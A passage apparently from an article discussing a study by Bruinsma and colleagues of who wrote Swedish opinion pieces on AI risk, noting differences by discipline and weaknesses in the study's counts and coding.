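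The academics' views differed by discipline. Computer scientists wrote 15 of the articles, none of them about long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the articles on long-term risk, including four by one mathematician.

These numbers are small, and the paper's totals differ slightly from its breakdown (it gives politicians 14 articles in one place and 12 in another). Each coder read a different share of the articles, so it is hard to know how consistently they distinguished short term from long term. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", but a colleague coded those two.

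A government's agenda can also differ from what its politicians write on opinion pages. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Swedish politicians may have written little about AI's risks because the important decisions were being made in Brussels. That explanation does not apply to British and American politicians, who also left most of the warning to scientists and company executives.
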